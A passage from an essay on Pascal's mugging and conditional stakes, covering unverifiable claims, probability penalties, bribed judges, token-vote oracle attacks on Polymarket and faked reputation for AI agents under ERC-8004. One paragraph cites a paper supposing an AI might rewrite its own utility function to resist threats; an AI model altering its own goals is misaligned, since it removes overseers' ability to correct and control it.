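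## Offers that no one can check

A conditional stake favors honest claimants only if someone can tell true claims from false ones at least some of the time. When a claim is expensive to check, the target can pay for a better judge. But Bostrom's mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and no judge could find out within Pascal's lifetime whether the mugger was telling the truth.

### Four obstacles to checking

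Some claims can't be checked until it is too late for a deposit to matter. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a modern mugger whose claim covers the next billion years of human history. The claimant, the target and the notary would all be gone before a deposit on that claim was settled, so the prospect of losing it would hardly affect anyone's behavior.

Some offers concern places or beings that nobody here can observe. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes a shifty man who asks for some pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people in another dimension. Even if he cast the spell that evening in front of a witness, the witness couldn't check whether it had saved anyone.

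Claims about what would have happened otherwise are hard to settle even when they concern ordinary, nearby things. In a pub, Balfour's mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines, and needs £2 more for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal can save humanity by buying the mugger a pint. He gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. But ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so on these figures buying the pint saves ten lives on average. If Pascal buys it and no plague comes, he will never know whether it saved anyone. He could test the story only by refusing, since humanity's survival would then prove it false.

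Happiness raises a different difficulty, because only Pascal knows whether a day was happy. If he receives the mugger's stake whenever he reports a miserable day, he has a reason to report one, and no notary can contradict him. Likewise, only the mugger knows whether he intends to keep his promise until the time comes to act on it.

A single promise can be hard to check for several of these reasons. Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal something that would mostly arrive too late to check and that only Pascal could feel, and he says he would deliver it using powers from a dimension nobody can visit.

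### Why the burden of proof doesn't help

A target might require the claimant to prove his claim by a deadline or forfeit the stake. This changes who loses the stake but doesn't help anyone learn whether the claim is true. If nobody can ever decide the claim, every claimant forfeits, honest or not, so the detection rate q and the wrongful forfeiture rate e are both 1. If the target has to prove the claim false instead, every claimant gets the stake back and both rates are 0. Deciding by coin toss makes both rates 0.5.

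The table applies the earlier formulas to a payment of 10, a delivery cost of 2 and a capital cost of 0.01.

| Rule for undecided claims | q and e | Honest claimants drop out above | Liars drop out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant forfeits the stake | 1 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| The claimant gets the stake back | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| The notary tosses a coin | 0.5 | 15.7 | 19.6 |

Under every rule, honest claimants drop out at a lower stake than liars because they also bear the cost of delivery. An Operator who could deliver for free would drop out at the same stake as a liar. No stake therefore deters liars while keeping honest claimants. If undecided stakes go to Pascal, a stake of 10 livres protects his money, but only because the mugger gives up 10 livres to get a wallet that contains 10 livres.

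Putting the burden of proof on the claimant helps when evidence exists and the claimant controls it. For example, if a company loses whenever its AI agent's logs are missing, companies with something to hide will lose more often than honest ones. But an Operator of the Seventh Dimension has no such records, or none that a notary could tell from forgeries.

### Testing part of the claim

Pascal can look for a smaller claim that somebody can check and ask for a stake on it. What he learns depends on which part of the promise he tests.

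The simplest test is a demonstration. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a poorly dressed man who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for five dollars. When the target scoffs, the man opens a portal edged with blue fire in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The portal is strong evidence that he has extraordinary powers, but much weaker evidence that he can save a googolplex of people, and weaker still that he will keep his promise.

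The possibility of trickery limits how much a demonstration can show, even about the mugger's power. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger's powers a probability of one in a quadrillion. Suppose the mugger correctly calls 50 coin tosses in a row. A guesser would have less than one chance in a quadrillion of doing so, so if trickery were impossible, Pascal should now think the powers about as likely as not. But the mugger might have rigged the coin. If Pascal thinks one fraud in a million could do that undetected, an Operator is only about a million times likelier than a fraud to produce this result, and his credence in the powers rises to just one in a billion. Further correct calls would barely raise it. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), Pascal remarks that after fifty heads in a row he would worry that he was crazy or living in a faulty simulation.

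A demonstration of powers can harm a target who keeps multiplying credences by rewards. Pascal thought an Operator had a 1 in 10 chance of keeping his word. If a conjuror with a trick coin had raised Pascal's credence in the powers to one in a billion, the promise would have been worth 100 million happy days on average, instead of 100, and Pascal would have been much keener to pay.

Staged delivery tests the mugger's honesty as well as his power. Suppose he delivers one happy day, then 10, then 100, and so on, and Pascal pays in proportion after each stage. The first five stages would take 11,111 days, or about 30 years. By then Pascal would have paid about a ten-trillionth of a livre, and the mugger would still owe him almost the whole reward. Pascal can't lose under this arrangement, but 30 happy years don't prove that quadrillions more will follow. If he paid for a later stage in advance,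 a patient fraud could deliver as promised until that payment arrived, then stop.

The target can also ask for a stake on a different claim that should be true if the main one is. Balfour's mugger says he has left his wallet at home, but he could stake his coat on the claim that the brewery develops vaccines and has fallen behind on its electricity bill. Pascal could then call the brewery to check. If it has paid its bill, the story is false. If it hasn't, the mugger may still have heard about the bill and made up the plague.

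A stake on such a proxy works like a stake on the main claim with an imperfect judge. If 98% of honest claimants would pass the test and only 20% of liars would, then q is 0.8 and e is 0.02, the same as for the accurate judge in the earlier examples. Liars who can choose the test will choose one they can pass, and q will fall toward zero. The target should therefore choose the test himself, after the claimant has committed to the details of his story.

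Proxies can also seem to support more than they do. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 forum post, contrasts the mugger with organizations that freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Such an organization can point to other people who trust it, some scientific support for its process and a life insurer willing to deal with it. But the insurer pays because the customer has died, so its involvement is not evidence that the revival will work.

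A comparison between similar cases is the best proxy for what would have happened otherwise. If a healer says his charm prevents fever, a notary can draw lots to decide which 100 of 200 villagers receive a charm, and later count the fevers in each group. The plague in Balfour's story can happen only once, so Pascal has nothing to compare it with.

A shorter deadline helps when a claim would take too long to settle. If an inventor promises a machine in ten years, the cost of capital limits the stake an honest inventor would accept to 12.9, barely more than the 12.5 needed to compensate the investor. Suppose the inventor instead stakes money on producing a working prototype within two years, and the judge still catches 80% of frauds. Honest inventors would then accept stakes of up to 8/(0.3 + 0.12) ≈ 19, even if 30% of them missed the new deadline, because they would expect their money back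 much sooner. A working prototype doesn't prove that the finished machine will work, so the investor should hold back part of the payment until the machine works.

### Paying witnesses to agree

The mugger might say he has already sold happy days to other people in town. Nobody can inspect their feelings, but the notary can question two customers separately and pay each 1 livre if their answers match. This is a simple form of peer prediction, a method that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for product reviews and other reports that nobody can verify.

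Suppose that 90% of customers have a happy day if the magic is real and 20% if it isn't, and that everyone initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely. A customer who had a happy day then sees a 77% chance that the other customer did too, and one who had an ordinary day sees a 72% chance that the other also had one. Either customer does best by telling the truth if he expects the other to do so. When both are truthful, each earns 0.75 livres on average.

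But the notary pays customers for agreeing, whether or not they tell the truth. If both customers always say they were happy, their answers match every time and each earns 1 livre. Later versions of the method ask many questions and subtract the agreement that people would reach by always giving the same answer. This removes the simplest way to cheat, but the notary still can't tell whether the customers agree because they had the same experience or because they heard the same rumor.

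Paying people for matching answers fails altogether when nearly everyone disbelieves the claim, because it discourages true reports of extraordinary events. Suppose the customers start out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the magic works. Even a customer who had a wonderful day will then attribute it to luck and think there is only a 20% chance that the other customer had one too, so he will earn more by reporting an ordinary day.

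### What a refusal to stake proves

Suppose Pascal asks for a stake on some part of the promise that a notary could check, and the mugger refuses. An honest Operator might have a good reason, such as owning nothing in this dimension. Liars should still refuse more often. If a refusal is 100 times likelier from a liar than from an honest Operator, Bayes' theorem reduces Pascal's credence by a factor of almost exactly 100, from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸. The promise is now worth

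10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 1

happy day on average, down from 100. The wallet is worth one happy day too, so Pascal no longer gains by paying. The mugger then promises 100 times as much:

10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 100

Pascal now has the same reason to pay as before. If a liar were a million times more likely to refuse than an honest Operator, the mugger would need to promise a million times as much. A refusal could rule out every possible promise only if Pascal were certain that an honest Operator would never refuse.

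Hiller and Hasan point to similar evidence in the mugger's request. Someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to ask for a wallet, so the request makes it less likely that the mugger has such powers. They conclude that his testimony shouldn't raise Pascal's credence at all. But unless the request rules out such powers entirely, the mugger can offset this evidence too by promising more.

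If the mugger put a large enough stake on a claim that a judge could check, Pascal wouldn't need this calculation. Without such a stake, Pascal has more reason to doubt the mugger, but the calculation may still favor paying. He needs a further reason to refuse, one that holds however large a reward the mugger promises.

### A policy of refusing

Pascal could make it a policy never to pay for an extravagant offer that isn't backed by a stake, so that fewer frauds would approach him. If he were known to pay without one, he might meet a thousand frauds a year and lose 10 livres to each, whereas he might meet none if he were known to refuse. Honest claimants who can afford a stake would have a reason to post it.

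The policy makes sense to anyone who doubts Pascal's arithmetic, but Pascal expects to gain 99 happy days from each mugging and 99,000 from a thousand. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. When Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who reason as he does, Pascal calls this good news. He then tries to choose a policy in advance and finds that, if he will judge each mugger's honesty correctly, accepting every time has the highest expected utility.

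Arnauld suggests allowing for mistakes in Pascal's guesses. Suppose half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal's guesses about which is which are worthless. The average chance is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger promises 1.5 times what would make the deal fair by Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the promise is worth 0.75 happy days on average, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 10,000 times as much, which is worth about 7,500 days on average, so he should plan to accept. Pascal would therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Russell also considers less extreme errors and finds that Pascal should still accept a large enough promise.

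In another practical argument, a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that someone who owned all the money in the world, and spent it $10 at a time on one-in-a-quadrillion chances, would be 94% likely to run out before winning. That would put most people off, but not Pascal, who doesn't mind risk and would multiply the remaining 6% by the reward.

A policy of refusal works better against threats than against offers. A threatener gains nothing by threatening someone who never gives in, so the policy can prevent the threat, whereas a target who refuses an honest offer loses the reward. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an artificial intelligence might even rewrite its own goals to make itself immune to threats. In its example, someone threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless a machine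 that values only paperclips complies, and the machine could give in even if its credence in the threat were only 10⁻¹².

*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* recommends the less sweeping policy "don't reward saying larger numbers". If we can check the calculation behind an offer to save 20,000 birds, we can care much more about it than about an offer to save 2,000. If a pamphlet writer picked the number, a larger one should make no difference. The policy works well for ordinary charities and investments, where people can often check the calculation. It also raises the question of whether a large number that nobody can check should make a claim less credible.

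### Probabilities that fall as the promise grows

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins. Few people would agree to go first, but Bostrom's Pascal does so when he states his credence before hearing the promise, and the mugger then names a reward large enough to outweigh it. Baumann replies that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised reward grows.

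Hiller and Hasan's Pascal follows this advice. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The probability that the mugger delivers one day is about one in a billion. However large x becomes, the promise is worth less than a millionth of a day on average. If the mugger refuses to post a stake, Pascal can divide that value by 100, and the mugger can't restore it by increasing x.

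Such a formula is hard to justify. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. If he can supply a quadrillion days, he may be able to supply a thousand times as many with no extra effort, so Pascal has no clear reason to find the larger promise a thousand times less likely. One possible reason is that liars choose their numbers to overcome doubt, while an honest Operator would report what he planned to deliver. A huge number is then evidence of lying, especially if the mugger has just multiplied it by 100 in answer to an objection. But it isn't clear that this evidence keeps getting stronger in proportion to the number.

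The economist Robin Hanson offered a different justification in a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's post. He suggested that whether many people come to harm should have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky later developed this into a "leverage penalty". If the fates of a million people depend on one person's choice, only one person in a million can be the one who chooses. Before looking at any evidence, your probability of controlling the fates of N people should therefore be at most about 1 in N.

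The penalty cancels the size of the promise. Suppose a mugger offers to save N lives and presents evidence a million times likelier if he is honest. The expected number of lives saved is roughly

N × (1/N) × 10⁶ = 10⁶

whatever N is. The mugger has to produce better evidence, and a stake or demonstration would matter because it provides some. Hanson's argument doesn't apply so directly to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Pascal would have to count days instead of people, and argue that few days in any life can decide the quality of quadrillions of others.

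Yudkowsky's story about the portal shows how assigning tiny probabilities to such offers can go wrong. If the target gives himself one chance in a googolplex of being able to save a googolplex of people, nothing a human could observe would change his mind, because it would always be more likely that his own neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the evidence. He refuses to pay while the sky burns. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. He rejects them because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, which would give everyone alive today an implausible amount of influence.

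The penalty is easier to accept for numbers that fit inside the visible universe. Yudkowsky estimates that it gives humans a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being in a position to shape all the life our universe could support. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and the eyes send the brain far more bits every second. For larger numbers, Yudkowsky finds it odd to believe in the portal and still value the offer only by the strength of the evidence. But he sees no better candidate than this penalty combined with a penalty for complexity.

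Hiller and Hasan's mugger has another way to defeat a formula that assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He introduces his Boss, who says that for every promise of x days, 2ˣ other Operators are silently promising the same. If Pascal applies his old formula to each of them, the expected reward has no limit. Pascal can replace x with 2ˣ in the formula, but the mugger can then describe an even more powerful Boss. Pascal admits that he chooses each new formula only to avoid paying.

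Pascal is still vulnerable to the mugger if his credence falls more slowly than the promised reward grows. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* notes that someone whose credences decline with the size of the reward may still take some long-shot gambles. If Pascal's credence halved each time the promise quadrupled, for example, the mugger could double the expected reward by quadrupling the promise.

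### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the reward. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same idea in 1714. If Pascal ignored any probability below one in a trillion, he would ignore the mugger before and after the refusal, however much the mugger promised. In less extreme cases, a refusal could bring a credence below the threshold, for example by reducing it from one in 100 billion to one in 10 trillion.

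One objection is that anyone can divide a large probability into tiny ones. Hiller and Hasan's mugger observes that he might knock Pascal out at any of a vast number of moments a quadrillionth of a second apart. The probability for each moment is negligible, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore them all and stand still. Pascal could add up the probabilities of related possibilities before applying the threshold, but he would need a rule for deciding which ones belong together. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled way to set the threshold but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

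A threshold also makes people turn down long shots that seem worth taking. In another example from Kaczmarek, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay her but not the man with the spell, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits what we know about the world, while a spell that works in another dimension would force us to abandon our best understanding of it. Kaczmarek therefore lets people ignore outlandish possibilities, which are those that could occur only if a theory we scarcely believe were true.

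This rule fits the mugger well because the Seventh Dimension remains outlandish however many zeros he adds to his offer. The rule also explains why a successful demonstration would make a difference, since Pascal would then have to take the Seventh Dimension seriously. But it doesn't specify exactly how little we must believe a theory before we may ignore it, so it still needs an arbitrary threshold, now for theories instead of events. Kaczmarek also admits that the warlord could be lying. A stake is useful in her case because a judge can check both the weather and whether the medicine arrives.

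Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that needs no threshold. It requires people to reject stochastically dominated options but not to maximize expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. When people are already very uncertain about how good the world will be, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value also stochastically dominate the alternatives. Gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme rewards do not, so Pascal may refuse to hand over his wallet. The rule also allows him to pay, because refusing gives him less chance of reaching the highest levels of value.

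### Limits on utility

Pascal can also refuse if there is a limit to how good any reward could be for him. Suppose nothing could be worth more to him than a trillion happy days. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the best possible promise would be worth 0.0001 days on average. After the mugger's refusal to put up a stake reduced Pascal's credence to 10⁻¹⁸, any limit below 10¹⁸ days would be enough for him to refuse.

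Bostrom stipulates that Pascal's utility is unbounded, but many real people may have bounded utility. The main objection to relying on such a bound is moral. According to *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, it is somewhat plausible that individuals have bounded utility for their own lives, but not that we may bound the value of other people's lives. If the total value of all lives had a ceiling, each additional happy life would add less value when more happy lives had already existed. Whether to make a sacrifice to save someone today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. A mugger can exploit the difference between these two bounds by promising to save lives in another dimension instead of offering Pascal happy days.

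### Opposite possibilities

Perhaps Pascal should also consider that some other being could reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. Hiller and Hasan argue that such possibilities balance the mugger's promise. The mugger vividly describes one remote possibility and omits its opposites, but Pascal has no reason to think bliss is likelier if he pays than if he doesn't. He can therefore ignore all of these possibilities without ignoring small probabilities in general. He should still step away from a man who might hit him, because standing still has no comparable advantage.

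The balance has to be extremely close. Suppose Pascal thinks he is 99% as likely to receive the reward if he refuses as if he pays. The difference in probability is 1% of 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸, so paying is worth one extra happy day on average. The mugger can then multiply the promise by 100, as he did after refusing to post a stake. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2007, writing that tiny differences between tiny probabilities would dominate a machine's decisions if the stakes were large enough.

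Balfour illustrates the problem with a comic story about shopping. The mugger warns Pascal that driving to one shop might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop's blue packaging might keep a future leader calm, while the other shop's orange packaging might provoke a rash decision. He can tell a frightening story about either choice, but that doesn't make the stories equally likely. If even the smallest difference in likelihood counts, he will have to compare such stories before everything he does.

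Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no evidence about which way the difference goes. This is persuasive when the mugger offers only words, and a refusal to stake anything strengthens it by giving Pascal another reason to disregard them. But treating the probabilities as exactly balanced is itself a precise judgment, and Pascal can barely estimate them. The argument also weakens as soon as the mugger produces any real evidence that payment helps.

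### True offers from people who can't stake

All these reasons for refusing would sometimes make a target reject a true offer. In Yudkowsky's story, the man with the portal vanishes when he is refused, and a googolplex of people lose the long and happy lives he would have given them. He could have posted almost anything as a stake, but an honest claimant with no money and no backer could not post one.

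When offers have a track record, the target can estimate how much he loses by refusing people who can't post a stake. Suppose one in 20 inventors who can't post a stake eventually returns 300 on an investment of 10. Backing 20 of them costs 200 and returns 300, so an investor who refuses them all gives up 100. If only one in 50 succeeded, backing 50 would cost 500 and return 300, and he would be right to refuse. The success rate also depends on his policy. Once people hear that he no longer asks for stakes, more liars will apply, and the rate may fall from one in 20 to one in 50.

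Nobody has a track record for Operators of the Seventh Dimension. A target who doesn't want to rule them out completely could set aside a small fixed sum, perhaps one livre a year, for offers that come without a stake. He would choose among them by the claimants' evidence, ignoring the size of their promises. A mugger could then get at most one livre a year, however much he promised.

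## Collusion, bought judges and disposable identities

Even when a judge can check a claim, a stake gives little protection if someone who handles it works for the claimant. Suppose the notary who holds the gold ring is the mugger's brother. When no coins arrive, he gives the ring back to the mugger, and the two split the money from Pascal's wallet.

If an accomplice secretly returns a share s of the forfeited stake, a liar loses only (1 − s)B. Leaving aside the cost of capital, the stake deters him when

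B ≥ w/(q(1 − s))

With a payment of 10 and a judge who catches 80% of lies, the usual stake is 12.5. If an accomplice returns 90% of the stake, the necessary stake rises to 125, and if he returns all of it, no stake is large enough. Pascal can't observe the returned share, s, so he has to find out who the holder, the guarantor and the judge work for.

### Holders, insurers and bettors on the claimant's side

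A fraudster can set up a fake escrow service for little more than the price of a web address. If the service holds his bond, he gets it back whatever happens. If it holds the target's payment, he can take the money, so the target is no better off than if they had paid him in advance.

The target can avoid this by choosing the holder himself and looking up its address instead of following the claimant's link. But an honest claimant then has to worry that the holder works for the target. One compromise is a program that releases the money only when two of three people agree: the claimant, the target and an outsider. The outsider can't take the money alone, though he can still side with an accomplice.

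The mugger might instead own an insurance company that promises Pascal 12.5 livres if the coins don't arrive. He pays the premium to himself, so it costs him nothing, and Pascal can't infer the risk from it. The mugger's potential loss depends on the company's reserves. If the company has 12.5 livres and must pay, he loses 12.5 as its owner, and the policy works as well as a bond. But he loses only 1 livre if that is all the company has, because he can let it go bankrupt. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with a company instead of a penniless man. Pascal can choose an insurer himself and pay for its investigation and profit, or he can insist that an independent holder keep the reserve for his policy.

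A sham bet with an accomplice is even cheaper than a hedge, and it doesn't require a stranger who will offer good odds. In a crowded inn, the mugger stakes 90 livres against his brother's 10 that the coins will arrive. The money stays in the family whoever wins, but onlookers conclude that he is at least 90% sure. On a betting site, a second account can take the brother's place. Pascal should therefore ignore bets between other people and ask the mugger for the same odds himself. An honest claimant who offers those odds to everyone may lose money to better-informed strangers, so he will want to limit the total he stakes.

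### The price of a judge

An independent notary may still take a bribe. Let L be what he expects to lose by ruling falsely, including the risk of a fine, the loss of future business and whatever value he puts on his honor. When no coins arrive, the mugger will pay up to B to save his ring, and the notary will accept anything above L. The mugger can therefore buy the ruling whenever

B > L

If Pascal's wallet is also in escrow, a favorable ruling is worth B + w to the mugger, so the notary must have more than that to lose.

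When the notary catches a liar, the liar loses the stake or pays a bribe, whichever is smaller. Suppose L is 5, so the bribe is about 5, and the notary catches 80% of lies. The mugger takes 10 from Pascal and expects to spend about 4 on bribes, so he gains about 6. Staking a ring worth 1,000 livres instead barely changes this, because he can still keep the ring by paying the notary about 5. To deter him, both the stake and L must be at least 12.5.

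A very large stake also encourages extortion. A corrupt notary can threaten to report that no coins came, and an honest mugger with 200 livres at risk will pay more to prevent this than one with 12.5. If Pascal receives the forfeited stake, he may also offer the notary a bribe, which is another reason to limit Pascal's share.

Judges can post bonds of their own. Suppose a false ruling needs t votes, each judge has posted a bond b, and a judge who votes falsely loses it with probability r. Sun and colleagues show that buying the ruling then costs at least trb on average, so a claimant who would gain g has no reason to try if

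b > g/(tr)

Each judge needs a bond of more than 8.3 if three votes decide the case, half of all false votes are discovered, and the claimant would gain 12.5. Someone must also be able to prove that a vote was false, which may be impossible in matters of opinion. If judges lose money only for approving bad claims, they will reject too many good ones. A judge who has posted no bond and works under a new name, as an ERC-8183 evaluator could, has almost nothing to lose.

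### Judging by token vote

UMA, a blockchain protocol, replaces the notary with a vote among people who own its digital token. It settles many of the bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), someone posts a bond and proposes an answer, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. If someone disputes it, token holders submit hidden votes and reveal them later, and the protocol fines those who voted incorrectly. The vote takes two to four days.

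Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1%.

The protocol has no independent source of truth, so an "incorrect" vote is one that disagrees with the result. Voters have two financial reasons to be honest. They want to be on the winning side and expect others to vote for the truth, and a false ruling could lower the price of their tokens.

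The second reason is weak for small holders. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) explains why for miners, who process a blockchain's transactions. Bribing many small miners can cost much less than they would jointly lose from the attack, because each one barely affects whether it succeeds. The same reasoning applies to voters. Suppose 1,000 voters each own $100 of tokens, and a false ruling would lower the price by 20%. Together they would lose $20,000. But a voter with a 1% chance of deciding the result expects to lose only 20 cents by voting falsely, so an attacker could buy 501 votes for about $100.

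An attacker may not have to pay even that. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a method that Andrew Miller devised. Suppose the mugger's coins never arrived, and 101 people vote on whether they did. Each voter on the winning side earns a reward P of 1 livre. The mugger promises 1.1 livres, slightly more than P, to everyone who votes "coins", but only if "no coins" wins. The table shows what one voter earns.

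| | She votes "no coins" | She votes "coins" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "no coins" | 1 | 1.1 (0 without the promise) |
| Most others vote "coins" | 0 | 1 |

Voting "coins" now pays her more whatever she expects the others to do. If everyone votes "coins", it wins and the mugger owes nobody anything. At most 50 voters can be on the losing side, so he needs only 55 livres to make his promise credible. He can lock that money in a program that pays out automatically. The locked money is itself a conditional stake, which he uses to avoid losing another.

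Buterin discusses a remedy from Paul Sztorc in which voters post deposits and the losing side forfeits more when the vote is close. If a voter could lose 20 livres, the mugger must promise her more than 21, and he needs over 1,050 livres for voters to believe him. This keeps out poor attackers, but a rich one who succeeds still pays nothing. Buterin thinks such votes may work in practice anyway, because some people vote honestly even when it costs them money. If enough do, the attack fails and the mugger has to pay everyone who helped him.

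Hiding the votes until the end doesn't prevent this attack, because the mugger's program can check each vote once the voter reveals it. If votes stayed secret forever, voters couldn't prove they had earned the bribe, but it would also be harder to fine those who voted falsely.

### Disputed rulings on Polymarket

The main complaints about UMA in 2025 were that people with enough tokens to influence a ruling might also have bet on it.

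Polymarket bettors traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. According to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), someone proposed "Yes" before there was any qualifying agreement. Someone else disputed that answer, but token holders voted to uphold it. The bond for proposing an answer was only $750, according to cryptonewz (2025). Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too early but refused refunds.

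It is less certain whether this was an attack. ForkLog relays a claim that one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. That is not a majority, so other holders must have voted "Yes" too. In another story, cryptonewz (2025) reported that UMA's supporters denied it was an attack. Either way, people who had correctly bet on "No" lost their money and had no further appeal.

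A larger dispute concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The first answer was "Yes", after he appeared in an outfit that many news outlets called a suit. Token holders voted on three disputes and rejected "Yes" each time, with about 93% of the votes. The market settled as "No" on July 8 after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports allegations of manipulation after both answers, and notes that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. The large majority doesn't show that voters agreed about the outfit, since they may have expected everyone else to follow the earlier ruling.

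Bettors had also protested in January over a $120 million market on whether the United States would ban TikTok, as Tim Craig of DL News reported. In December, a dispute over whether Polymarket had launched its own American platform went to a blockchain vote. Bettors had put more than $59 million on the question, and the company had opened the platform only to a small group of testers (Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025)). Vague wording is enough to cause disputes like this one or the one about the suit, even if nobody bribes a judge.

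Nechepurenko notes that a newer version of UMA's system can restrict who proposes answers. This should reduce premature proposals, which caused more than half of the disputes that Liu and colleagues studied, but it doesn't change who votes.

Liu and colleagues also propose estimating, before each vote, how much someone could gain from a false result, and requiring at least that much stake behind the votes needed to control it. Anyone who thought the vote was wrong could then post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of those who had voted falsely and compensate the victims. Everyone would have to trust this reviewer. In simulations based on past markets, a reward of about $120 or less attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets the system accepted, under middling assumptions about the cost of checking.

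### Random panels and appeals

A claimant can't bribe judges in advance if he doesn't know who they will be. But he may already control some of the pool from which a program draws them. The table shows his chance of controlling a majority of a random panel.

| Share of the pool he controls | Panel of 3 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 79% |

A larger panel protects much better than a smaller one if most of the pool of judges is honest, but less well otherwise. Judges also have to be paid, and if each of 15 judges charges 1 livre, a hearing costs more than the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet.

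Appeals reduce this expense. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) favors a larger panel and a higher fee or bond for each successive appeal, so that large panels meet only when a dispute persists. A claimant who has bought three judges then has to buy seven more, and perhaps 15 after that. If he expects the target to keep appealing, he has little reason to buy the first three.

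Rising fees favor whoever has more money. If the three rounds cost 2, 6 and 18 livres, a target who has 10 left after paying the mugger can't afford the third. Outsiders could pay his fee in return for part of the loser's bond, but they will do so only if they can tell who is right. Each appeal also delays the return of an honest claimant's stake.

Random selection fails if one person can join the pool under many names. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have deposited, so splitting a deposit among several names doesn't improve a person's chance of selection, as Sun and colleagues explain. But a rich claimant can still buy a large share of the pool under his own name.

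### Invented customers

Inventing accomplices is cheaper than recruiting real ones. Instead of posting a stake, a claimant can point to hundreds of satisfied customers and say that cheating would ruin his reputation. If he invented the customers, that reputation is worth only what he spent inventing them.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. Clients leave scores in the reputation registry, and independent checkers can record their findings in the validation registry. The standard doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account and rating the agent from there.

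In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains between the launch in late January 2026 and May 13. They found no working validation registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
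| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

One perfect rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. Because the registry sets almost no limit on scores, one review can also ruin a competitor's average. The most-reviewed agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

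The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This could catch some honest people, such as customers of the same exchange. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9. There has been little to steal so far, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace.

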